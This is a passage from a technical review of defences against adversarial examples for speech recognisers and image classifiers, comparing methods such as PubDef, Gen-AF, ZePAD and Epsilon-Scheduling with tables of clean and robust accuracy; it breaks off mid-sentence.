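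But stopping the attacker's chosen sentence is much easier than recovering the right one. For the longest sentences, accuracy under attack (one minus the character error rate) rose only from 24.7% to 40.1%, while accuracy on clean versions fell from 86.1% to 64.8%. That loss may be acceptable for stopping someone from issuing commands to a voice assistant, but the defence is little help against an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong transcript.

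Purification worked better in a test by Liao and colleagues. They put AudioPure, the method on which Kühne and colleagues based theirs, in front of an undefended Whisper-small in English. AudioPure lowered WER under PGD from 61.1 to 8.4 and raised clean WER only from 4.75 to 6.17, though WER under the momentum attack was still 27.3. The language, recogniser and attack budget all differ from those in Nafez and colleagues' comparison, so it is hard to say which difference made purification work better.

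In both studies, the attacker computed the perturbations without accounting for the cleaning step. Nafez and colleagues warn that attackers who know about such a step can often bypass it.

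## Image classifiers trained on attacks from public models

Long before Base-AFT, researchers trained image classifiers on perturbations computed on fixed outside models. They first did this in 2017 to correct a flaw in adversarial training, and later to defend against attackers who only have access to public models.

### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, multi-step attacks such as PGD were too slow for training on a collection as large as ImageNet, so researchers trained on single-step attacks instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how this can go wrong. A single-step attack relies entirely on the gradient at the original image. A network can therefore lower its training loss without becoming robust, by curving its loss surface so sharply around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. In that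 case

$$L(x_{\text{one-step}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

and the network meets only weak attacks during training.

An adversarially trained version of Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, had this flaw. At ε = 16, it misclassified 26.6% of test images under a single-step attack computed on the network itself, and 36.3% under the same attack computed on an undefended network. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient on the network itself raised the first figure to 64.8%.

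To fix this, they computed some of the training perturbations on other networks with frozen weights. The network being trained can't weaken these perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate under transferred attacks was 27.0% with this method, compared with 34.5% after single-step adversarial training and 44.4% with no defence. Error on clean images was 20.2%, compared with 19.8% and 19.6% respectively.

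The method gave little protection against white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that multi-step attacks succeeded about as often against networks trained this way as against the flawed Inception v3. Better transfer attacks later overcame the defence too. In a note added in April 2020, the researchers reported that one such attack cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%. They also wrote that multi-step adversarial training had become feasible on ImageNet and had superseded their results.

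In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked several recent defences but left this one out because its security claims covered only black-box attacks. They did examine a closely related defence, cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on perturbations computed on a first. It kept about 16% accuracy under a white-box attack, while standard adversarial training kept over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

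Nafez and colleagues used ten-step attacks for both standard adversarial fine-tuning and Base-AFT, so the single-step flaw probably doesn't explain why the standard method did worse on speech.

### PubDef's attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, returned to fixed source models for a different reason. They argue that an organisation can already stop many attacks without changing its model. It can keep the weights secret, return only the predicted class, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. None of this stops a perturbation crafted elsewhere, so that is the attack they train against. Their attacker

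- has white-box access to every public model trained for the same task,
- cannot train or fine-tune a model, and
- can submit adversarial images, but not the long series of queries that a query-based attack needs.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Sitawarin and colleagues justify it on the grounds that expertise and labelled data are expensive, but concede that a determined, well-funded attacker could train a surrogate and might bypass the defence. The assumption is even weaker when the target was fine-tuned from a public base model, because fine-tuning that base takes much less data than training a classifier from scratch.

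### The game and the training loss

PubDef assumes an attacker who chooses only a source model and an attack algorithm, whereas a white-box attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. With *s* models and *a* algorithms, PubDef's attacker has *s* × *a* possible strategies, which makes it practical to treat the problem as a game.

Suppose the defender trains a separate classifier against each attack strategy and picks one at random for each image. Linear programming then finds the best probabilities for the attacker and defender to use when choosing among their options. With four source models and PGD on CIFAR-10, the defender can expect 73.0% accuracy. Each classifier does well against the source it was trained against and worse against some of the others.

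Training a single classifier against all four sources works much better. Its accuracy is 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. There is no known efficient way to find the optimal strategies in this second game, but even the simplest choice beats the exact solution to the first one. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{i=1}^{sa} \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}), y\big)\Big]$$

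where f_θ is the classifier, x_adv,i is the image perturbed by strategy i, and the weights π_i sum to one. As in Base-AFT, the perturbations don't depend on θ. Equal weights amount to assuming that the attacker picks a strategy at random. The researchers also tried giving more weight to whichever attacks currently did the most damage, but this mattered little on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 88.9% across six weighting rules. On ImageNet it ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%.

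Fixed perturbations also reduce the compute needed for training, because the defender can generate them once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a 50-epoch run takes as much compute in total as 26 epochs of standard adversarial training.

To choose the sources, they sort public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and training for robustness to image corruption. They take one model from each group, then swap in another from the same group if its attacks do more damage. They use only three groups for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet because public ℓ2-trained models are hard to find.

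### Accuracy with and without an attack

For each dataset, the researchers gathered 24 public models, half of them trained normally and half robust, and attacked each with 11 algorithms. PubDef trains on PGD perturbations from only three or four of these models. The robust accuracy below is for the most damaging of the 264 combinations of model and algorithm.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
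|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best white-box adversarial training | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Best white-box adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

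PubDef outperforms white-box adversarial training on both measures in all three datasets, the same pattern as Base-AFT in speech. Its clean accuracy is close to the undefended model's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 5.3 points lower on CIFAR-100, which is harder to call negligible.

The adversarially trained models in the table are the most robust published ones that share PubDef's architecture. Larger robust models exist, and some are among the 24 sources, so the table doesn't compare PubDef with the best models that white-box adversarial training can produce.

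The robust accuracy may also be too high for every defence in the table. It is measured against the single attack that works best on the whole test set, but different attacks succeed on different images. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack tried fails on it, which can lower the accuracy but never raise it. The stricter count matters here because PubDef's attacker may submit more than one version of an image.

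### How much depends on the choice of source models

PubDef loses fairly little accuracy against attacks it was not trained on. Its accuracy against the most damaging attack used in training is 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. Unseen attacks, which use new source models, new algorithms or both, lower these figures by 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points.

Robust accuracy depends on which kinds of source model are used in training. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 88.6% to 83.4% if training leaves out the ordinary source model, and to 80.6% without the ℓ∞-trained one. It falls to 60.1% without the ℓ2-trained model and to 56.9% without the corruption-robust model, both below the 68.8% of white-box adversarial training. In each case, the most damaging attack comes from the missing group. Adding more models from groups already included helps much less. Going from four sources to 8, 12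 or 24 raises robust accuracy by about one point and lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount.

Training on any single source is worse than training on four. The best single sources gave a little over 55% robust accuracy, and an ℓ∞-trained source gave little protection against attacks from ℓ2-trained models. Base-AFT also trains on a single source, the base model. This helps because the base model is the attacker's most obvious source, but an attacker who suspects the defence might do better with another public model.

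Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef works against unfamiliar attacks because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations. They found some evidence for this among adversarially trained source models. Perturbations from different ℓ∞-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and about 15 dimensions captured 90% of their variation on the images examined. The similarity was only 0.04 for ordinarily trained source models, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the explanation doesn't account for PubDef's success against attacks from those models.

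An alternative defence penalises similarity between the new model's gradients and those of the public models, instead of training on the perturbations. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 49.9% robust accuracy, with 86.1% clean accuracy.

### White-box and query attacks

PubDef has no white-box robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues report that PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%, and they recommend it only where the organisation can keep the weights secret. It would therefore be a poor choice for an app that runs the model on users' phones. The Base-AFT speech recognisers kept some protection in their white-box tests, but those tests measured WER rather than accuracy and used different budgets, so they don't show that Base-AFT is the stronger defence.

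PubDef is also vulnerable to attackers who can query it. The Square attack needs no gradients and instead repeatedly changes the image and observes the model's confidence scores. After 1,000 queries, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.8%, while the white-box adversarially trained model kept 67.3%.

Adding random noise to each input, an existing defence against query attacks, raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%. But it also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, only 3.9 points above the adversarially trained model with the same noise. PubDef therefore loses most of its advantage on ordinary images if the organisation has to rely on noise to stop query attacks. Limiting the number of queries, where practical, would avoid this loss of accuracy.

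### Robust public models as sources of attacks

Later studies, though not designed as replications of PubDef, support its decision to include robust models among the sources. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports that nine attacks against 181 image classifiers worked best when the source and target were either both defended or both undefended. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended source beat the undefended ones by an average of 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that tests using only undefended sources can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

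*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found a larger gap. Adversarially trained classifiers kept 48.1% accuracy against perturbations from ordinary models, but less than 27% against those from other adversarially trained models.

The main evaluation of ensemble adversarial training used attacks computed only on undefended networks, although Tramèr and colleagues add that one of their defended networks withstood perturbations computed on another. The evaluation also used a budget of 16, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, consider too large for measuring transfer. A perturbation of that size can lower accuracy by spoiling the image, even if the two models share no weakness. With a budget of 4, Wang, Zheng and colleagues still found transfer within each family of defences they tested. They warn that a public defended model may therefore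 serve as a surrogate for a private one.

Once a model has been hardened during fine-tuning, its base model may no longer be the best one for crafting attacks against it. Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer poorly between two models with the same architecture if only one is robust. This may apply to a hardened model and its ordinary base, though the hardened model also started from the base's weights. A defence could therefore look strong against attacks crafted on the base but still be vulnerable to attacks crafted on a robust public model for the same task, if one exists.

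### When the source is the model's own ancestor

PubDef and Base-AFT assume much the same attacker and use similar training, but PubDef's classifier doesn't have to share any weights with its source models. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's weaknesses, so the defence has to undo them. But its defender knows which public model the attacker is most likely to use, and doesn't have to guess which of 24 public models matters.

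The base model may also perform a different task from the fine-tuned one. PubDef's source models predict the same classes as the target, so an attacker can raise their classification loss. A general-purpose image model may have no output for the fine-tuned model's classes, or no classifier at all, in which case the attacker must disturb its latent representation instead.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, studied this case with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Their attack uses the public base model to find a small perturbation for each image that greatly changes the model's latent representation. Fully fine-tuned models had an error rate of 93.1% under this attack at ε = 10, averaged over three base models and ten datasets. The error rate was 50.7% under Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, which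 is the same for every image.

Zheng and colleagues then used both kinds of perturbation for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained at ε = 4, to preserve clean accuracy, and tested at ε = 10. Of the three base models, AugReg was pretrained on labelled images, MAE was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and DINO was pretrained without labels to give similar representations to different views of an image. The undefended rows come from the paper's main experiment with full fine-tuning.

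| Base model | Training perturbations | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under per-image attack (%) | Accuracy under universal attack (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AugReg | None | 98.6 | 8.1 | 80.3 |
| AugReg | Universal | 97.7 | 26.3 | 97.9 |
| AugReg | Per-image | 90.5 | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| MAE | None | 98.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| MAE | Universal | 96.5 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| MAE | Per-image | 96.4 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
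| DINO | None | 98.8 | 25.2 | 91.6 |
| DINO | Universal | 98.3 | 24.4 | 98.4 |
| DINO | Per-image | 89.1 | 88.1 | 89.7 |

Training on per-image perturbations protects all three models against both attacks. Training on universal perturbations doesn't protect the DINO model against the per-image attack and protects the AugReg model only slightly. This isn't surprising, because the universal perturbation barely affected those two models before fine-tuning, so they had little to learn from it.

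For MAE, training on the universal perturbation works slightly better. Zheng and colleagues found that MAE is most easily disturbed in its earliest layers, which Ban and Dong's attack targets. The two kinds of perturbation probably exploit much the same weakness there.

Per-image training raises the error rate on clean images sharply for two of the base models, from 1.4% to 9.5% for AugReg and from 1.2% to 10.9% for DINO. PubDef lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy on the same dataset. The attacks add few errors beyond these. The clean error rate may rise because Zheng and colleagues follow Mądry and colleagues in training on perturbed images alone, whereas PubDef and Base-AFT also include a loss on clean inputs. If so, adding a clean loss might recover much of the accuracy.

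The small experiment covers one easy dataset and two attacks, both of which the researchers also used in training. It has no white-box test or comparison with standard adversarial fine-tuning. It does show that training on perturbations from the base model can protect image classifiers, not only speech recognisers, as long as the perturbations resemble the ones the attacker will use.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

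Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the base model, while parameter-efficient methods freeze those weights and train a small number of new ones. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to some of the base model's weight matrices, and AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules alongside some of its layers. Both save memory and storage, but Zheng and colleagues found that they leave the model more vulnerable to attacks computed on the base model than full fine-tuning does.

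| Attack | Error rate, full fine-tuning (%) | Error rate, LoRA (%) | Error rate, AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Universal perturbation (Ban and Dong) | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| NRDM, an older per-image attack | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues' attack | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

These averages cover the same three base models and ten datasets. The gap is small for the strongest attack, which succeeds in nearly every case. The figures also include images that the models misclassify even without an attack, and on some datasets the parameter-efficient models are less accurate on unattacked images.

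Differences in clean accuracy can't explain the clearest case, a DINO model fine-tuned to read photographed house numbers. Its clean accuracy is between 96% and 98% with all three methods, but its error rate under the strongest attack is 37.1% with full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer.

The difference remains when the base model is robust. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained vision transformer and found that attacks succeeded almost 10 percentage points more often with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, at similar clean accuracy.

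Their explanation is that parameter-efficient methods change the base model's features less. They found that the base and fine-tuned models' latent representations of the same images were more alike after parameter-efficient tuning. An organisation that chooses LoRA to save computing power therefore keeps more of the base model's weaknesses and has more reason to use a defence during fine-tuning.

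## Adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary image encoders

Small perturbations easily fool nearly all widely used public image models, so an organisation that wants a robust classifier usually has to start from a non-robust one. Standard adversarial fine-tuning often works badly on such models, and the resulting model may classify even clean images little better than chance.

Two studies suggest that much of this loss is avoidable. A 2024 method called Gen-AF updates the public model much more slowly than the new classifier on top of it. A 2025 method trains on clean images first, then enlarges the perturbation budget gradually.

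### Attacks that work without knowing the task

An image *encoder* outputs a latent representation instead of a label, and each organisation adds a classifier for its own task. An attacker can download the encoder without knowing what that task is. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, described the attacker's problem as finding one perturbation δ, reused for every image, such that

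$$g(x+\delta) \neq g(x), \qquad f(g(x+\delta)) \neq f(g(x)), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where g is the public encoder and f is the private classifier. The attacker can only work on the first condition. Almost any perturbation changes the representation a little, so the attacker tries to change it so much that the label changes too.

The AdvEncoder attack trains a generator network to produce such a perturbation. The generator learns to push representations away from their clean positions and to alter fine texture, which image networks rely on heavily. The attacker can train the generator on images from an unrelated dataset. With the generator trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 57% to 94% of images across fourteen encoders when the private task was also CIFAR-10, and on 30% to 72% when it was STL-10, a different collection of photographs in ten classes.

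More recent attacks can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to make a separate perturbation for each image, so that the encoder represents the perturbed image almost exactly like a "threat image" the attacker has picked. The private classifier then tends to give both images the same label. Averaged over ten encoders without defences, the attack worked on 61% to 100% of images, depending on the datasets.

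### Existing defences against these attacks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tested existing defences before designing Gen-AF. The encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, and the private task was GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 categories. They attacked the models with AdvEncoder and with Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

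- They preprocessed the images with nineteen kinds of noise, blur, compression and other distortion. Even at the highest strength, AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time. Fog and snow effects cut clean accuracy by over 50% on average at the lowest strength.
- They pruned the encoder by deleting its less important weights. The attacks weakened only slightly until at least 60% of the weights were gone, by which point clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%.
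- They distilled each encoder, which means training a new network to imitate it. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, and clean accuracy fell noticeably.
- They applied TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines the ordinary loss with a penalty on how much the output changes under attack. When they trained only the classifier this way, the average success rate again stayed above 50%.

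The last result occurs because, if the encoder stays frozen, the attacker has the exact weights of most of the private model. Training the whole model with TRADES improved robustness but considerably reduced clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the defender has to change the encoder enough to remove its weaknesses, but not so much that it loses what it learned in pretraining.

### How Gen-AF trains the model

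In the first of its two stages, Gen-AF trains the whole model on PGD examples. The learning rate is 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the classifier, so the classifier can learn the new task quickly while the encoder changes slowly.

The first stage also adds a penalty that keeps the relations between images intact under attack. For each pair of images i and j, it computes a weight from their representations:

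$$W_{ij} = \frac{2 - (\cos_{ij} - \rho_j)}{\sum_{k \neq j} \big(2 - (\cos_{ik} - \rho_k)\big)}$$

Here cos_ij is the cosine measure between the two representations, and ρ_j is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour. The correction by ρ_j stops tightly packed images from dominating, and the denominator makes each weight relative to image i's other pairs. Together, the weights form a graph of which images the model treats as similar. Gen-AF builds one graph from the clean images (W^c) and one from the perturbed images (W^a), then penalises the difference:

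$$\mathcal{L}_{gr} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[W^c_{ij}\log\frac{W^c_{ij}}{W^a_{ij}} + (1-W^c_{ij})\log\frac{1-W^c_{ij}}{1-W^a_{ij}}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two graphs match. Gen-AF multiplies it by 20 and adds it to the classification loss on perturbed images.

Zhou and colleagues describe this penalty as preserving the encoder's pretrained knowledge, but both graphs come from the model being trained, so the penalty doesn't stop clean and perturbed representations from drifting away from the public encoder together. Anchoring embeddings to the base model, as later defences for image-text models do, would prevent this drift more directly.

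The low learning rate seems to be a major reason the encoder is preserved. In a test with one encoder on STL-10, first-stage clean accuracy was 77.8% at the chosen rates, 56.1% when the encoder's learning rate was ten times higher, and 24.5% when it was a hundred times higher. Robust accuracy also fell, from 75.9% to 54.9% and 22.1%.

The second stage tries to recover clean accuracy. It first ranks the layers by how much the model's robustness depends on them. For layer i, it looks for the small change to that layer's weights that raises the adversarial loss most:

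$$RC_i = \max_{\lVert\Delta\theta^{(i)}\rVert_p \le \gamma\lVert\theta^{(i)}\rVert_p} \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta + \Delta\theta^{(i)}) - \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta)$$

A small RC means that changing the layer does little harm to robustness. Gen-AF takes the 20% of layers with the smallest RC and fine-tunes them on clean images, keeping the other layers frozen. Fine-tuning a larger share of the layers raises clean accuracy further but generally lowers robustness.

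### Fixed or fresh adversarial examples

The paper is inconsistent about when Gen-AF computes its adversarial examples. The printed algorithm runs PGD over the training images once, before the first stage, and stores the results. The encoder is still the public one at that point, so Gen-AF would train on fixed perturbations from the base model, much as Base-AFT does.

However, the formula for the training loss includes the search for a perturbation, which normally means repeating the search at every training step. The formula is not very reliable evidence of this, because it specifies the perturbation that minimises the loss, while an attack needs the one that maximises it.

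The running times fit the algorithm better. An average epoch took 20.9 seconds with Gen-AF and 60.9 seconds with TRADES on the same kind of pretrained encoder. Computing the perturbations only once would save about that much time. However, the average may also include the second stage, which is fast because it needs no perturbations.

Even with fixed examples, Gen-AF would differ from Base-AFT because its perturbations would depend partly on an untrained classifier. A public image encoder has no classifier for the new task, and the algorithm doesn't train one before running PGD. The perturbations might therefore disturb the encoder less than an attack aimed at its representations. In Base-AFT, the public speech recogniser can already transcribe speech, so perturbations that raise its loss cause real errors.

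### Accuracy across encoders and tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on encoders from ten pretraining methods and two pretraining datasets, across six tasks and against five universal attacks at ε = 10. The table shows their results averaged over the ten encoders. ImageNet-20 consists of twenty randomly selected ImageNet classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Pretraining data | Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF (%) | Gen-AF under AdvEncoder (%) | Gen-AF under Ban and Dong's attack (%) |
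|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals-10 | 80.0 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 94.9 | 99.9 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-20 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet | Animals-10 | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 | 68.0 |
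| ImageNet | GTSRB | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-20 | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 71.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 67.5 |

These are large improvements on undefended models. Without a defence, AdvEncoder changed about 70% of predictions on average for the encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

Gen-AF's averages include some near-complete failures. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 using NNCLR (a method based on nearest neighbours), Gen-AF reached 84.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet-20 but only 14.2% under Ban and Dong's attack. With DINO pretraining on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 34.7% under AdvEncoder. An organisation would have to test its own combination of encoder and task before trusting the defence.

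The improvements in clean accuracy are harder to believe. Adversarial training rarely raises clean accuracy, but here it appears to add 26 points on Animals-10. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they trained the ordinary models. If they trained those models less thoroughly, or left the encoder frozen, some of the gain would come from the extra training rather than the defence.

The baseline can differ greatly between studies. A later study, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026), used the same ten pretraining methods and one more. With pretraining on CIFAR-10, its baseline averaged 66.4% on SVHN, compared with 93.0% in the Gen-AF study. Gen-AF's 86.4% is almost 7 points below its own baseline but would be 20 points above the later study's.

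For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN for all ten encoders. The largest drop was on STL-10, where clean accuracy with BYOL, another pretraining method, fell from 83.2% to 60.6%. Because these cases have strong baselines, they are probably a better guide to how much clean accuracy the defence loses than the cases where accuracy rose.

Each of the five attacks applies one perturbation to every image. Zheng and colleagues' per-image attack does much more damage than Ban and Dong's, so Gen-AF's robust accuracy may be lower than reported even against an attacker who has only the base model. Zhou and colleagues did not test white-box attacks or an adaptive attacker.

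### Three encoders instead of one

Lei, Yang and Zhang's own defence, ZePAD, avoids some of the trade-off by using three encoders. It adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders with a graph penalty like Gen-AF's and trains a third on clean images only. ZePAD combines the predictions of the classifiers on top of the encoders, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The researchers expect the third encoder's classifier to be the most confident on clean images and the other two to be more confident on perturbed ones.

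For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD's average clean accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below its baseline on STL-10 to 28.2 points above it on SVHN. The large gains depend on the low baselines, but clean accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 stayed almost level. ZePAD requires more computation because every image has to pass through three networks.

The Gen-AF paper reports that clean accuracy rose from 62.81% to 68.69% for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. To motivate ZePAD, Lei and colleagues write that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the 81.99% figure comes from a different encoder, pretrained on CIFAR-10.

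### When adversarial fine-tuning fails to learn the task

Zhou and colleagues also compared Gen-AF with three kinds of adversarial training, using STL-10 and two encoders pretrained on ImageNet. One of the three, MART, gives different treatment to images the model already misclassifies.

| Method | SimCLR, clean (%) | SimCLR, AdvEncoder (%) | MoCo v2+, clean (%) | MoCo v2+, AdvEncoder (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
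| Ordinary training | 62.8 | – | 65.0 | – |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 22.2 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| MART | 42.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 | 69.1 | 66.0 |

AdvEncoder barely affects the first three defences, which do badly because they misclassify so many clean images. Standard adversarial fine-tuning of MoCo v2+ reaches only 13.7% clean accuracy on a task where guessing would give 10%.

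The researchers matched settings such as budgets and numbers of epochs, but they don't report choosing a separate learning rate for each competing method. Gen-AF did about as badly as standard adversarial fine-tuning when its encoder's learning rate was too high. Part of Gen-AF's advantage could therefore come from a better choice of learning rates.

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, showed that the problem is widespread. They call it *suboptimal transfer* when adversarial fine-tuning leaves clean accuracy well below what ordinary fine-tuning of the same model would give. They first adversarially fine-tuned two non-robust vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on five datasets. A budget of ε = 1 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%. At ε = 4, the smallest drop was 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy fell below 5%.

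The adversarially fine-tuned models learned almost nothing for much of their training. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. At ε = 4, it didn't start to rise until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256 (everyday objects), about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (car models) and some point after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft variants).

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay as the time until validation accuracy passed 5%. The correlation between this delay and the severity of suboptimal transfer was above 90%. A longer delay leaves less time to learn, which may explain the correlation, but a task that is difficult under attack could also cause both the delay and the low final accuracy. The researchers leave open whether other factors contribute.

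### Enlarging the budget during training

Their remedy, *Epsilon-Scheduling*, lets the model learn the task before it has to resist attacks. With a target budget ε_g, the budget at epoch t is ε(t) = α(t)ε_g, where

$$\alpha(t) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

The budget is zero until epoch T₁, then rises linearly to the target at epoch T₂. Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, so the model trains on clean images for about the first quarter of the 50 epochs and at the full budget for about the last quarter. With a target of ε_g = 8, the budget at epoch 20 would be 8 × (20 − 12)/(37 − 12) = 2.56. They based both values on their first experiment, in which Swin had nearly finished learning the aircraft task by epoch 11 of ordinary fine-tuning, and the average delay under adversarial fine-tuning was about 37 epochs.

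They also propose a measure called *expected robustness*, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at each whole-number budget and average between neighbouring points. This distinguishes a model that fails under the slightest perturbation from one whose accuracy declines slowly, even if both have the same accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets.

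The measure is less suitable for judging security. An attacker allowed a budget of 8 has little reason to stop at 2, so weighting every budget equally gives a lot of credit for accuracy under weak attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues note that a defender can choose different weights to match the expected threat.

The table averages results over the six non-robust models in the main experiment, including two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The tasks include Caltech-256, Cars, Aircraft, CUB (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). All robust accuracies come from white-box attacks on the fine-tuned model, so they are not comparable with Gen-AF's.

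| Target budget | Task | Clean, fixed budget (%) | Clean, schedule (%) | Robust, fixed budget (%) | Robust, schedule (%) | Expected, fixed budget (%) | Expected, schedule (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | Aircraft | 6.4 | 69.2 | 3.5 | 29.8 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| 4 | Caltech-256 | 65.4 | 81.0 | 43.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| 4 | Cars | 25.7 | 82.4 | 14.2 | 45.3 | 20.0 | 65.3 |
| 4 | CUB | 47.2 | 77.4 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 56.6 |
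| 4 | Dogs | 46.0 | 70.8 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| 8 | Aircraft | 2.6 | 64.8 | 1.8 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 41.3 |
| 8 | Caltech-256 | 50.4 | 75.5 | 25.7 | 33.6 | 37.5 | 54.5 |
| 8 | Cars | 4.7 | 77.3 | 2.5 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 54.2 |
| 8 | CUB | 19.5 | 70.2 | 5.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 42.3 |
| 8 | Dogs | 20.0 | 59.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 30.1 |

The schedule improved every average, and it raised clean accuracy and expected robustness for all 30 combinations of model and task at both budgets. The largest change was for the convolutional version of CLIP on Cars at ε = 4, where clean accuracy rose from 2.8% to 90.9% and robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1%.

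The comparison somewhat favours the fixed budget, because the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for that method and reused the settings for the schedule. The results held up in a smaller test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. On Cars at ε = 4, the scheduled Swin model kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 43.2% under the usual attack.

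Increasing the budget gradually matters as much as starting with clean images, as variations on Swin's schedule for Cars at ε = 4 show:

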